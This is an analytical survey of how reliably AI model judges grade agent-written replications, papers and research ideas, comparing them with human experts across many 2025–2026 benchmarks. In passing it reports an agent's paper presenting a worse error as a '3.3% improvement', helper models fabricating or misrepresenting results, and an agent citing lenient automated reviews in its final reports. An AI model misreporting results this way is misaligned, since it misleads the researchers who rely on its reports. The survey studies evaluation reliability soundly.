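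*Idea2Plan* (2025) fills the first gap with a similar test, though it covers research plans instead of replications. Two annotators graded 30 model-written plans and agreed on 88.4% of the questions (a kappa of 0.768), and a third person settled the rest. The best judge, GPT-5, had an F1 of 0.937. Every judge gave more false passes than false fails. A written plan is much shorter than a code repository, so the higher F1 doesn't show that GPT-5 would do as well on JudgeEval.

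Starace and colleagues call SimpleJudge a "reasonable stand-in" for a human judge, though they accept that it is less accurate than an expert. That description seems fair for comparing a submission that scores 5% with one that scores 40%. But the test covered five papers and didn't measure how well human graders agree with each other, so it can't support conclusions from a gap of a few points.

### What Replica's human studies measured

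Falck and colleagues collected their 117 rankings in two studies. The participants had PhDs or were working toward them. They received the paper, the original figure, and each agent's code and work record. They then ranked several replications of the same figure from best to worst, without knowing which agent had made each one.

Researchers tested whether the rubric judge matched human opinion better than the simpler judge, using 76 rankings from 19 people. Each participant ranked six replications of a figure. The researchers chose ten tasks, each from a different paper, from among those on which the judges disagreed most. When the judges put a pair of replications in opposite orders by more than a trivial margin, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time. The p-value was 0.109, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur about 11% of the time if people had no preference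 between the judges.

Disputed pairs are an efficient way to compare two judges, because a person's opinion can't show which judge is better when both prefer the same replication. But this means the 63% is not the rubric judge's overall agreement with people. Suppose the two judges order 90% of all pairs the same way, and people agree with them on 90% of those. If people side with the rubric judge on 63% of the remaining pairs, its overall agreement is 0.90 × 90% + 0.63 × 10% = 87.3%, and the simpler judge's is 0.90 × 90% + 0.37 × 10% = 84.7%. With these invented figures, both judges match people well and the choice between them hardly matters. If people agreed with the shared verdicts only 60% of the time, both judges would be poor, but the figure for disputed pairs would still be 63%.

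The low Kendall's tau figures for Replica come from these disputed tasks. If there were no ties, the rubric judge's tau of 0.19 would mean that it ordered about 60% of pairs as a person did. The equivalent figures would be 58% for the simpler judge, which had a tau of 0.15, and 65% for a second person. A non-significant result on ten unusually contentious tasks is too weak to support Falck and colleagues' conclusion that their judge "reliably captures human taste".

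The other study selected cases in the opposite way. Falck and colleagues used only tasks where the judge had scored an attempt by Faraday, the agent they trained, at least 0.2 above attempts by both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Eleven people made 41 rankings, and 71% of these put Faraday's attempt first, compared with the third expected from random ordering. This is good evidence that a large lead in the judge's scores usually corresponds to a difference that experts can see. The researchers say it doesn't show whether people prefer Faraday on average, because the study included only tasks where Faraday had a large lead.

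One study therefore covers cases that are unusually hard for the judge, and the other covers cases that should be unusually easy. Neither measures the judge's accuracy on a random sample of replications or includes a replication by a human researcher.

Falck and colleagues also used the judge on tasks that the human studies didn't cover. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks that a model had invented by changing a paper's dataset or claim. It beat Claude on five of eight larger experiments, which allowed up to eight hours and eight GPUs. The researchers caution that nobody had validated the judge on either kind of task. Its scores on the larger experiments seem particularly risky to trust, since a ten-minute inspection would cover much less of the work.

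### Newer judges

OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and much stronger models are now available. No one appears to have published a test of 2026 models on JudgeEval. A current model in SimpleJudge would probably score above 0.83, but the evidence for this comes from other tasks.

RuVerBench is the broadest of these tests, with 18 judges. Its main statistic is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. The coding records meet 698 of their 843 requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would have an ordinary accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

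Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate judge of research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on coding records, at 89.4%. Two separate groups of people labelled the whole benchmark and agreed on 90.4% of the items, and a recheck settled their disagreements. Against the final labels, the two groups averaged 94.5% accuracy on reports and 90.5% on coding records, so the best model judges were about as accurate as people.

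On coding records, this average combines two very different scores. The hired annotators, who had to understand programming and technical English, scored 94.8%, and the internal group scored 86.2%. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group but clearly worse than the hired annotators. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the final labels came from their answers. It also favours the model, because Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Real rubrics would contain some of these, and a judge would have to grade them.

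Two other benchmarks report very high agreement. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well agents learn from experience over long tasks. Its judge, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched human labels on 96.86% of rubric items. In *BIABench*, Claude Sonnet 5 and an expert agreed on 97% of the critical items that both graded.

A high agreement rate can mean little when failures are rare. In *BIABench*, the expert failed only 8 of the 221 critical items, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, caught four of the eight failures. Kappa was 0.52, which is moderate, but this estimate is very uncertain with so few failures. *BIABench* also compared the judge's overall score for how well the agent worked in each attempt with the score implied by the expert's grades. The judge's scores were only 0.02 higher on average,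 but the correlation was 0.54, so the judge often disagreed with the expert about which attempts were better.

Lee and colleagues tested some of the most recent judges, coding agents running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judges agreed with the scientists on 104 of the 125 major weaknesses that the rubrics covered (83%), compared with 64% for criticisms of quality and impact. Stronger models therefore still have trouble grading requirements that depend on the quality of an argument. The test included only criticisms, so it can't measure how often the judges fail good work.

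Newer judges can match careful non-specialists at grading clear requirements, even in long records of coding work. There is weaker evidence that they can spot rare but serious failures. A replication judge needs both abilities, and none of these tests measured them on replications of machine-learning papers.

### Repeated grading and majority votes

Most of the recent judges give very similar grades when they grade the same work again. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 rubric items five times and gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of them. The judge in *Continual Learning Exam* gave the same label in all three runs on 553 of 556 items.

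Different judges agree with each other much less than one judge agrees with itself. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines whether the numbers in agent-written papers can be traced to the experiments. When its official judge and a second judge regraded some submissions, each repeated 93% to 100% of its own grades, but they agreed with each other on only 82.3% of requirements, with a kappa of 0.51. The two judges in *RubricAtlas* agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints. Wherever two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, and repeating the grading wouldn't show which.

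Peng and colleagues had a judge grade each item several times and took the majority verdict. This improved accuracy, especially on coding records, but almost all of the gain came within three to five votes. By then the random errors had mostly cancelled out, leaving the judge's consistent errors. Replica's three gradings per attempt therefore seem about right, and a tenth grading would do little to improve the judge's agreement with people.

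Peng and colleagues tested only votes by a single model, but a vote among different models might help more. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar accuracy in RuVerBench but made mostly different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. If three judges were each wrong on 11% of requirements and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 3%. Real judges share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

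Judges also differ in strictness. In RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude was the strict one. A judge's strictness on one kind of work may therefore not carry over to another.

Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects on a judge's accuracy. Peng and colleagues added an instruction to pass a requirement only when the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding records, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, by 11.8 points but lowered the stronger Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Anyone who changes a judge's model or prompt therefore needs to test it against experts again.

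The choice of judge affects rankings less when the score gaps between agents are clear. In *RubricAtlas*, one judge scored 36 pairs of agents more than one point apart, and the other judge reversed the order of only one of these pairs. All of the graded work came from agents, so the result doesn't show that rankings of agents against people would be equally stable.

### Pass or fail, or partial credit

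PaperBench grades each leaf requirement pass or fail, while Replica scores each question between 0 and 1. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, compared pass/fail grading with a scale that allows partial satisfaction. They collected 2,593 expert-written requirements for research reports. Nine experts and three model judges graded reports from three commercial agents, marking each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For the pass/fail version, the researchers counted partial satisfaction as a fail.

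Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible grade. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 for pass/fail grades and 0.53 to 0.57 for three-level grades. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative.

Part of this difference is automatic, because merging two grades removes every disagreement between them. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer grades, about 0.5 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three. Measured from these rough baselines, the judges got about half of the way to perfect agreement on the pass/fail scale and a third of the way on the three-level scale. Pass/fail still looks better, but by less than in the raw figures. The judges also never graded pass/fail directly, and they might have drawn the line elsewhere if asked to.

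Pass/fail grading loses little information when a rubric is detailed. A submission that implements three of four necessary steps can pass three leaf requirements and fail one, so the total reflects the partial success. With only five questions, as in Replica, pass/fail grades would allow six possible totals, and many replications would tie. Finer scores make sense for Replica, but judges will probably disagree more about each score.

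Sharma and colleagues also found that the wording of requirements affects agreement. Adding short examples to the requirements raised pass/fail agreement by one to three points. Having a model expand and rephrase them lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The researchers suspect that the longer wording changed the requirements' meaning and emphasis. The drop is a good reason to have an expert check a rubric's wording before a judge uses it, though it doesn't show that rubrics a model writes from scratch, as in Replica, are always unreliable.

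## Automated reviewers of research papers

An automated reviewer usually has less information than a replication judge. It reads the finished paper without the code or logs, and it applies a general review form instead of a rubric written for that paper. Researchers have tested these reviewers mainly on whether they can predict which papers a conference accepts. People wrote the papers in those tests, and there is much less evidence about how well the reviewers grade papers written by agents.

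### From a paper to a verdict

The reviewer in *The AI Scientist* follows the guidelines that NeurIPS gives its human reviewers. A program extracts the raw text from the paper's PDF and passes it to GPT-4o without the figures. GPT-4o then lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, scores its soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score and a confidence rating, and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. The prompt includes one example review. After rounds of self-revision, the model acts as area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' reviews, and combines its five reviews into one. Each review costs 25 to 50 cents.

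In the developers' tests, self-revision and the example review each raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Combining five reviews made the scores less variable but not noticeably more accurate.

The final verdict can be the model's own recommendation or depend on whether the overall score reaches a threshold. The developers tried both, using a threshold of 6 ("weak accept" on the NeurIPS form) for GPT-4o. The choice matters a great deal for some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended accepting 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Requiring a score of 8 cut that to 20%, but the reviewer then rejected 61% of the papers that ICLR had accepted.

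*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, uses the same basic design but replaces GPT-4o with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model reads all five reviews and makes the final decision itself.

### Accuracy against conference decisions

These tests use the conference's decision to accept or reject a paper as the gold label. The NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed that this label is noisy. The human benchmark measures how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's in the 2021 experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that this experiment covered 10% of submissions.

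The table combines results from both versions of the automated reviewer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly.

| Reviewer | Papers | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% | 0.49 |
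| GPT-4o, own recommendation | ICLR 2022 | 4% | 76% | 60% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, score of at least 6 | ICLR 2022 | 31% | 39% | 65% | 0.57 |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% | 0.67 |

The 2024 reviewer's 70% accuracy looks less impressive given that rejecting every paper would have been 59% accurate, because ICLR had rejected most of them. The 70% figure is based on GPT-4o's own recommendations, which rejected three-quarters of the accepted papers. With the score threshold of 6, the errors are split more evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but accuracy falls to 66%.

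The o4-mini reviewer and the human committees have the same balanced accuracy on the 2025 papers but make nearly opposite errors. The committees rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted and seldom accepted one that the other had rejected. The o4-mini reviewer accepts about half of the rejected papers and seldom rejects an accepted one. Lu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of human reviewers, which is true of its balanced accuracy but not of its strictness.

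Lu and colleagues also report that their reviewer beats the human committees on F1, by 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. Much of this lead has little to do with better judgement. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 papers in the test, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.44 \times 1}{0.44 + 1} = 0.61$$

That already exceeds the human figure, which comes from a different set of papers. With the error rates in the table, the human committees would have scored about 0.57 on the 2025 papers. Balanced accuracy is a fairer comparison because a reviewer that accepted every paper would score only 50% on it.

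Because the o4-mini reviewer is lenient, its rejections are more informative than its acceptances. Out of 100 papers like those in the 2025 test, it would accept about 66, and ICLR would have accepted 37 of those (56%). It would reject the other 34, and ICLR would have rejected 27 of those (78%).

The 2025 papers matter because o4-mini could not have seen the decisions on them during training. Balanced accuracy was three points lower on them than on the older papers. Lu and colleagues say that memorised decisions may have helped the model on the older papers, though the margins of error are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance.

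*The AI Scientist* makes another comparison that favours the model. The automated reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, whereas the scores of two individual human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14. The paper concludes that the model aligns better with the average reviewer than human reviewers align with each other. But an average of several reviews contains less noise than a single review, so anyone's scores should correlate with it more strongly. If each paper had three human reviewers, a fourth person's scores would be expected to correlate with their average at about

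$$0.14 \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.14}} = 0.21$$

On this estimate, the model did slightly worse than one more human reviewer would have done.

All of these correlations are low, partly because human reviewing is so inconsistent. The committees also had the authors' replies to the reviews, which the automated reviewer lacks. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that authors in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment replied separately to each committee's reviews.

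*APRES* had different models compare papers using reviews they were given, and the models disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees had. The paper treats this as evidence that its system is reliable, but the models may agree because they overlook the same things.

### Three newer models on ICLR 2026 papers

o4-mini dates from April 2025, and a more recent comparison used much stronger models. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as orals, the talks that ICLR reserves for a small fraction of submissions. Only 224 of the 13,718 submissions they retrieved were orals.

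The researchers matched each oral with a poster and a rejected paper on a similar topic, so that differences in ratings wouldn't simply reflect differences between subfields. They removed any sign of the decision from the PDFs and turned off web search. Each model then reviewed each paper once, with the same instructions, and rated it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 marginally above it. The table shows the median ratings, with the human reviewers' ratings for each paper averaged first:

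| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. None of them reliably rated orals above posters, although the human reviewers did. The models also never gave a 0 or a 10, while the human ratings covered the whole scale. This is rating compression, in which a grader uses only a narrow part of the scale and so gives good and bad work similar scores.

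Compression at the top of the scale can hide differences in quality between agents' and researchers' papers. Suppose a group of researchers writes papers as good as the typical oral and an agent writes papers as good as the typical poster. The human reviewers' medians would put the researchers 1.17 points ahead, but the medians from any of the three models would show a tie, and someone could report that the agent had matched the researchers.

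Gemini's medians are two points higher than the other models' in every category. With a threshold of 6, it would accept at least half of the rejected papers, much as o4-mini did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated rejected papers and posters about as humans did, but rated orals lower. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the overly generous model, so a developer's older models are a poor guide to how strict its newer ones will be, and any threshold needs to be reset for each new model.

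The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers. Conference decisions depend partly on the human ratings, so the two are bound to agree fairly well. The human rating is also an average of several reviews and can take values such as 5.33, while each model wrote a single review and had only six ratings to choose from. Averaging several reviews by the same model might reveal a small difference between posters and orals that a single coarse rating hides.

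The reported test results for accepted against rejected papers also seem inconsistent with the stated sample of 300 papers, and fit a sample of about 150 better. If the real sample was smaller, the models still clearly separated accepted from rejected papers, but the study would have been more likely to miss a modest difference between posters and orals.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also grouped the weaknesses listed in the reviews into 14 themes by similarity of wording and meaning. Many of the same themes appeared in the models' and the humans' reviews, but missing comparisons with baselines (existing methods that a new one should beat) came up more often in the models' reviews, and the cost of running a method came up more often in the humans'. A paper could therefore get a better rating from a model by adding more baselines, even if its method was too expensive for anyone to use.

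### When experts disagree about the reports

The human reviewers in these tests judged human-written papers. *The Alien Space of Science* is more relevant to agents because its judge and its human participants assessed the same agent-written reports. An automated pipeline refined research ideas, ran small experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI. Each compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced the ideas, and five people saw each pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, applied the same criteria as the participants.

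Two participants who saw the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the judge and a participant. Such low human agreement limits how well any judge could do. Suppose that on every pair, each participant has the same chance $p$ of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two participants agree if they both choose that report or both choose the other one:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.58$$

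This gives $p = 0.70$, so even a judge that always chose the generally preferred report would match individual participants only 70% of the time. If opinion was more divided on some pairs than on others, the limit would be lower.

Under these assumptions, 68% is close to the best possible score. The judge also agreed with the majority of the five participants on 8 of the 10 pairs. An ideal judge would match about 8.4 on average, because a panel of five would sometimes favour the less popular report.

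With only ten pairs, though, a much worse judge could have got a similar result. A judge that chose the generally preferred report in only 60% of pairs would match individual participants 54% of the time, the lower end of the 95% interval for GPT-5.5. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 does better than chance on these reports, but it doesn't establish how much better.

Low human agreement also makes the result harder to interpret. The participants may have disagreed because the two reports in a pair were about equally good, in which case the study provides little evidence about pairs that clearly differ in quality. They may also have wanted different things from a report or read it too quickly to notice its flaws, so a judge could match their preferences and still miss serious errors. Agents wrote every report, so the study can't show whether the judge would compare an agent's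 report fairly with a researcher's.

### From human papers to agents' papers

Lu and colleagues validated their reviewer on human papers and then used it to measure how well their system, also called The AI Scientist, does research. The system's papers scored higher when it used newer models, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.517$). Scores also rose when the system had the resources to run more experiments. The researchers conclude that future versions will be substantially more capable.

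That conclusion requires the reviewer to grade agents' papers as accurately as it grades human-written ones. Newer models also write better, so a reviewer that reads only the paper could reward clearer writing even if the experiments had not improved.

Agents' papers can contain faults that are rare in human papers or hard to see in the text. *The AI Scientist* examines one of its system's papers in detail. The paper proposed a method for generating data with two parallel networks, one for overall structure and one for fine detail. The developers found several problems:

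- The code enlarged the input for the detail network but then used only the first two dimensions, which largely defeated the purpose.
- The paper named V100 graphics cards as the hardware, but the experiments had run on H100s. The agent had no way of knowing which cards it was using.
- It described a change in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better.
- It referred to some results as "Run 2", a label left over from the experiment log.

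The automated review lists none of these as weaknesses. Its criticisms are a lack of theory, high computing requirements, unclear passages, simple datasets and too few tests of individual design choices. These are reasonable, but most would apply to many machine-learning papers. One question in the review, about how the enlargement affects the input to the detail network, comes close to the coding error without identifying it.

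A careful reader could have caught the false improvement and the stray label from the text alone. The wrong hardware and the coding error are harder to catch because finding them requires the logs or the code, and human conference reviewers would probably miss them too. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. Human authors usually know what hardware they used and what their code does, so reviewers can take some of this on trust, but that trust is less justified when an agent wrote the paper.

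Conference decisions can't show how well a reviewer detects hidden faults. If a committee accepted a paper without noticing that its code was wrong, an automated reviewer that also accepted it would be scored as correct. The tests also don't cover papers written to manipulate an automated reviewer.

The reviewer's acceptances can become less reliable when a smaller share of papers deserves acceptance, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers and only 10 deserve acceptance. With the error rates from the 2025 test, the o4-mini reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 good papers and 47 of the 90 others. Only 15% of its acceptances would be deserved, compared with 56% in the 2025 test. A human committee with the NeurIPS error rates would accept about 5 good papers and 15 others, so 24% of its acceptances would be deserved. Reporting that a reviewer accepted more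 than half of an agent's papers could therefore be misleading.

With the organisers' permission, Lu and colleagues submitted three of their system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers had agreed in advance to withdraw all three.

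This is real evidence that the system can write a paper that satisfies human reviewers, but we can learn little from it about the automated reviewer. Three papers are too few to test whether its scores track human ones. The researchers had also picked the most promising outputs by hand, partly by checking that the code ran without errors and did what the paper proposed. This screening removed some of the faults that an automated reviewer would find hardest to detect. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

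### Agent papers reviewed by experts on the same question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of automated and expert reviews of agents' papers. The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its persona. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days and \$3,000 for model usage, plus computing power for experiments.

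Researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agent's papers on a six-point scale. They had spent months on the same questions, so they were better able to spot weak research than a typical conference reviewer. They gave the persona paper a 2 ("Reject") and the tabular-data paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

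The agent had also collected automated reviews as it worked. One reviewer was a separate model instance that was given only the PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The agent could send drafts to three outside tools as well: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. The separate instance never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The experts didn't recommend acceptance either, but the instance usually gave a "Weak Reject", which was one step above the experts' verdict on the persona paper and two steps above it on the tabular-data paper.

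The Stanford tool was the most lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools were far more critical. Anyone relying on the Stanford tool alone could have reported that the agent's drafts were good enough to publish. The agent cited the favourable reviews as important context in its final reports on both projects.

The final automated reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms. In the tabular-data paper, the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The expert called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The automated review included a similar objection, that negative results for six hand-designed statistics could not establish the general claim. Both reviews of the persona paper noted that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

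The automated reviews were worse at conveying which criticisms mattered most. They listed the flaws that the experts considered most damaging alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as similarly important. This may partly explain why the automated verdicts were too mild, since a reviewer who notices every serious problem in a paper can still overrate it by giving those problems too little weight.

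Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code and found five cases in which one of the agent's helper models had made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five before the final draft, so reviewing these papers did not test whether automated reviewers can spot invented results. The faults that led the experts to reject the papers were mostly visible in the text, so the automated reviewers had a fair chance of finding them.

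The experts' scores may also be somewhat harsh, because the experts knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers' poor quality unambiguous, and both papers broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The main limitation is that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have matched the experts' decisions just as well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the automated reviewers recognised poor quality or would have rejected anything. They repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, and the automated reviewers again rejected its drafts, but those drafts had many of the same weaknesses, so the question remains open. A proper test would need some agent-written papers that experts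 consider good.

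## Model judges of research ideas

A judge has even less to check in a research idea than in a paper, because an idea has no results yet. Graders can compare a replication with the original results, and they can roughly check their judgment of a paper against the conference's decision. Finding out whether an idea works takes weeks or months, and if the project fails, the person who carried it out may be at fault rather than the idea. Researchers therefore test model judges of ideas against expert opinions, although the experts are also guessing how the work would turn out.

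### Scoring one idea or choosing between two

A model judge can rate research ideas one at a time on dimensions such as novelty and feasibility, or compare two ideas and pick the better one. The judge's strictness matters less in a comparison because it affects both ideas, but some judges change their answer when the two ideas swap places.

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had four models score and then rank 70 one-page proposals from student teams. The models rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, clarity, breadth of application and soundness, and gave an overall score. The prompt described both ends of each scale, so a 5 for feasibility meant "highly feasible with current resources, data, and technology". For each research question, each model then received all the proposals, along with its own evaluations, and ranked them. Human reviewers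 applied the same criteria.

GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human average than an individual reviewer's were (0.48 points away, compared with 0.57), but it was worse than a reviewer at ranking proposals. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the human average, compared with 0.58 for a reviewer. Scores from Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, were about as close as a reviewer's, but its rankings were practically unrelated to the human ones (Kendall's tau of 0.02). The average human rating was about 3.4, so a judge that gave nearly everything a 3 or a 4 would seldom be far off, even if it couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones.

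The comparison somewhat favors the reviewers because each reviewer's own scores were part of the average. The ranking test was also narrow. The 35 teams worked on 20 questions, and each team submitted a draft and a revision, which means many of the ranked pairs were two versions of one team's proposal.

### Ideas from researchers and from a model

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the best-known comparison of human and model ideas, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same seven topics. Both the researchers and the system followed the same template. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and model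 ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Rewriting removes clues such as formatting and favourite phrases, so reviewers have to judge the content. It can't hide a model's tendency to propose certain kinds of method. It may also help some writers more than others, for example by making a good idea in clumsy prose easier to follow.

The 79 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since most of the researchers came up with theirs for the study.

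To measure how consistent the experts were, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas and checked whether the other half agreed, which it did 56.1% of the time. The best model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing between pairs, agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The same judge had done better with papers, picking the accepted one from pairs of ICLR submissions about 71% of the time.

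In a follow-up study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas written by either other researchers or the model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's original lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

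The follow-up covered only 43 projects, too few to determine precisely which group's ideas were better. But it does show a limit of every test that uses experts' opinions as gold labels. A judge that agreed perfectly with the original reviewers would have rated the model's ideas higher, but that lead did not hold up in the experiments.

### Fourteen judges in Ideation Arena

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers on ideas from 24 systems, 14 of them models working alone and ten of them agents. Each system received the titles and abstracts of the works that a published paper cites, but not the paper itself, and proposed a new method. The researchers compared two proposals at a time for the same task, in a field they knew, without seeing the systems' names. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather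 invest time and resources in, or called the pair a tie or both bad.

When the 14 models judged the same pairs, their agreement with the experts on overall quality ranged from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Random guessing would have scored 50.6%, slightly above half because of how the measure credits ties. The models agreed with the experts least on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. This weakness matters because feasibility problems appear when someone tries out an idea.

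Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that current judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. However, they also report that the experts agreed with each other on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Every judge, even GPT-4o, agreed with the experts more often than that.

The 56.8% agreement is hard to believe, though. By the same reasoning as for the reports in *The Alien Space of Science*, it would mean that even a perfect judge could match individual experts only about 68% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than that. It is also inconsistent with the experts' Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. For a choice between two equally common answers, that alpha requires about 80% agreement, while 56.8% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.14. Ties change these numbers, but not by enough to reconcile them.

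The paper's main conclusion about judges depends on how often the experts agree, which its own figures leave uncertain. If they agree about 80% of the time, all the judges fall well short, but if they agree 57% of the time, the judges do as well as could be expected.

Some of the pairs were also easy to judge. Going by the experts' votes, the strongest system should beat the weakest about 97% of the time, but it should beat the second strongest only about 52% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with experts fairly often across all pairs and still be of little use for choosing between two good systems. Comparing agents' ideas with researchers' ideas will be similarly hard if the two are close in quality.

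The researchers also swapped the order of the proposals in 500 comparisons for 11 of the judges. GPT-4o gave a consistent verdict 45% of the time, while the others ranged from 71% to 93%. Length had a smaller effect. When the two systems were of similar strength, the judges preferred the longer proposal on overall quality 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the experts.

Small differences between the judges mean little. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with experts more often than Kimi K2 on the full set (68.8% versus 65.1%) but less often on the 500 comparisons (64.6% versus 70.2%).

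### Scientists judging hypotheses about their own work

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses based on their own recent preprints. A model extracted the question and background from each preprint, and the researchers discarded extracts that revealed the preprint's own hypotheses. Twenty-six systems then proposed hypotheses from the remaining extracts. Each scientist rated five of these on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Most of the preprints were in biology or medicine, and the sample deliberately excluded the repository where most machine-learning preprints appear.

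Three judges rated the hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the literature. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. Part of the problem was that the judges' ratings bunched in the upper middle of a nine-point scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

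Bao and colleagues also tested whether the judges' scores ranked pairs of hypotheses in the same order as the scientists' ratings. The o4-mini judge got 43% of pairs right on novelty and 41% on feasibility. It probably fell below 50% because it often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score and the ties counted as wrong. A judge that tied on a fifth of the pairs and got 54% of the others right would score 43%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would choose between two hypotheses directly.

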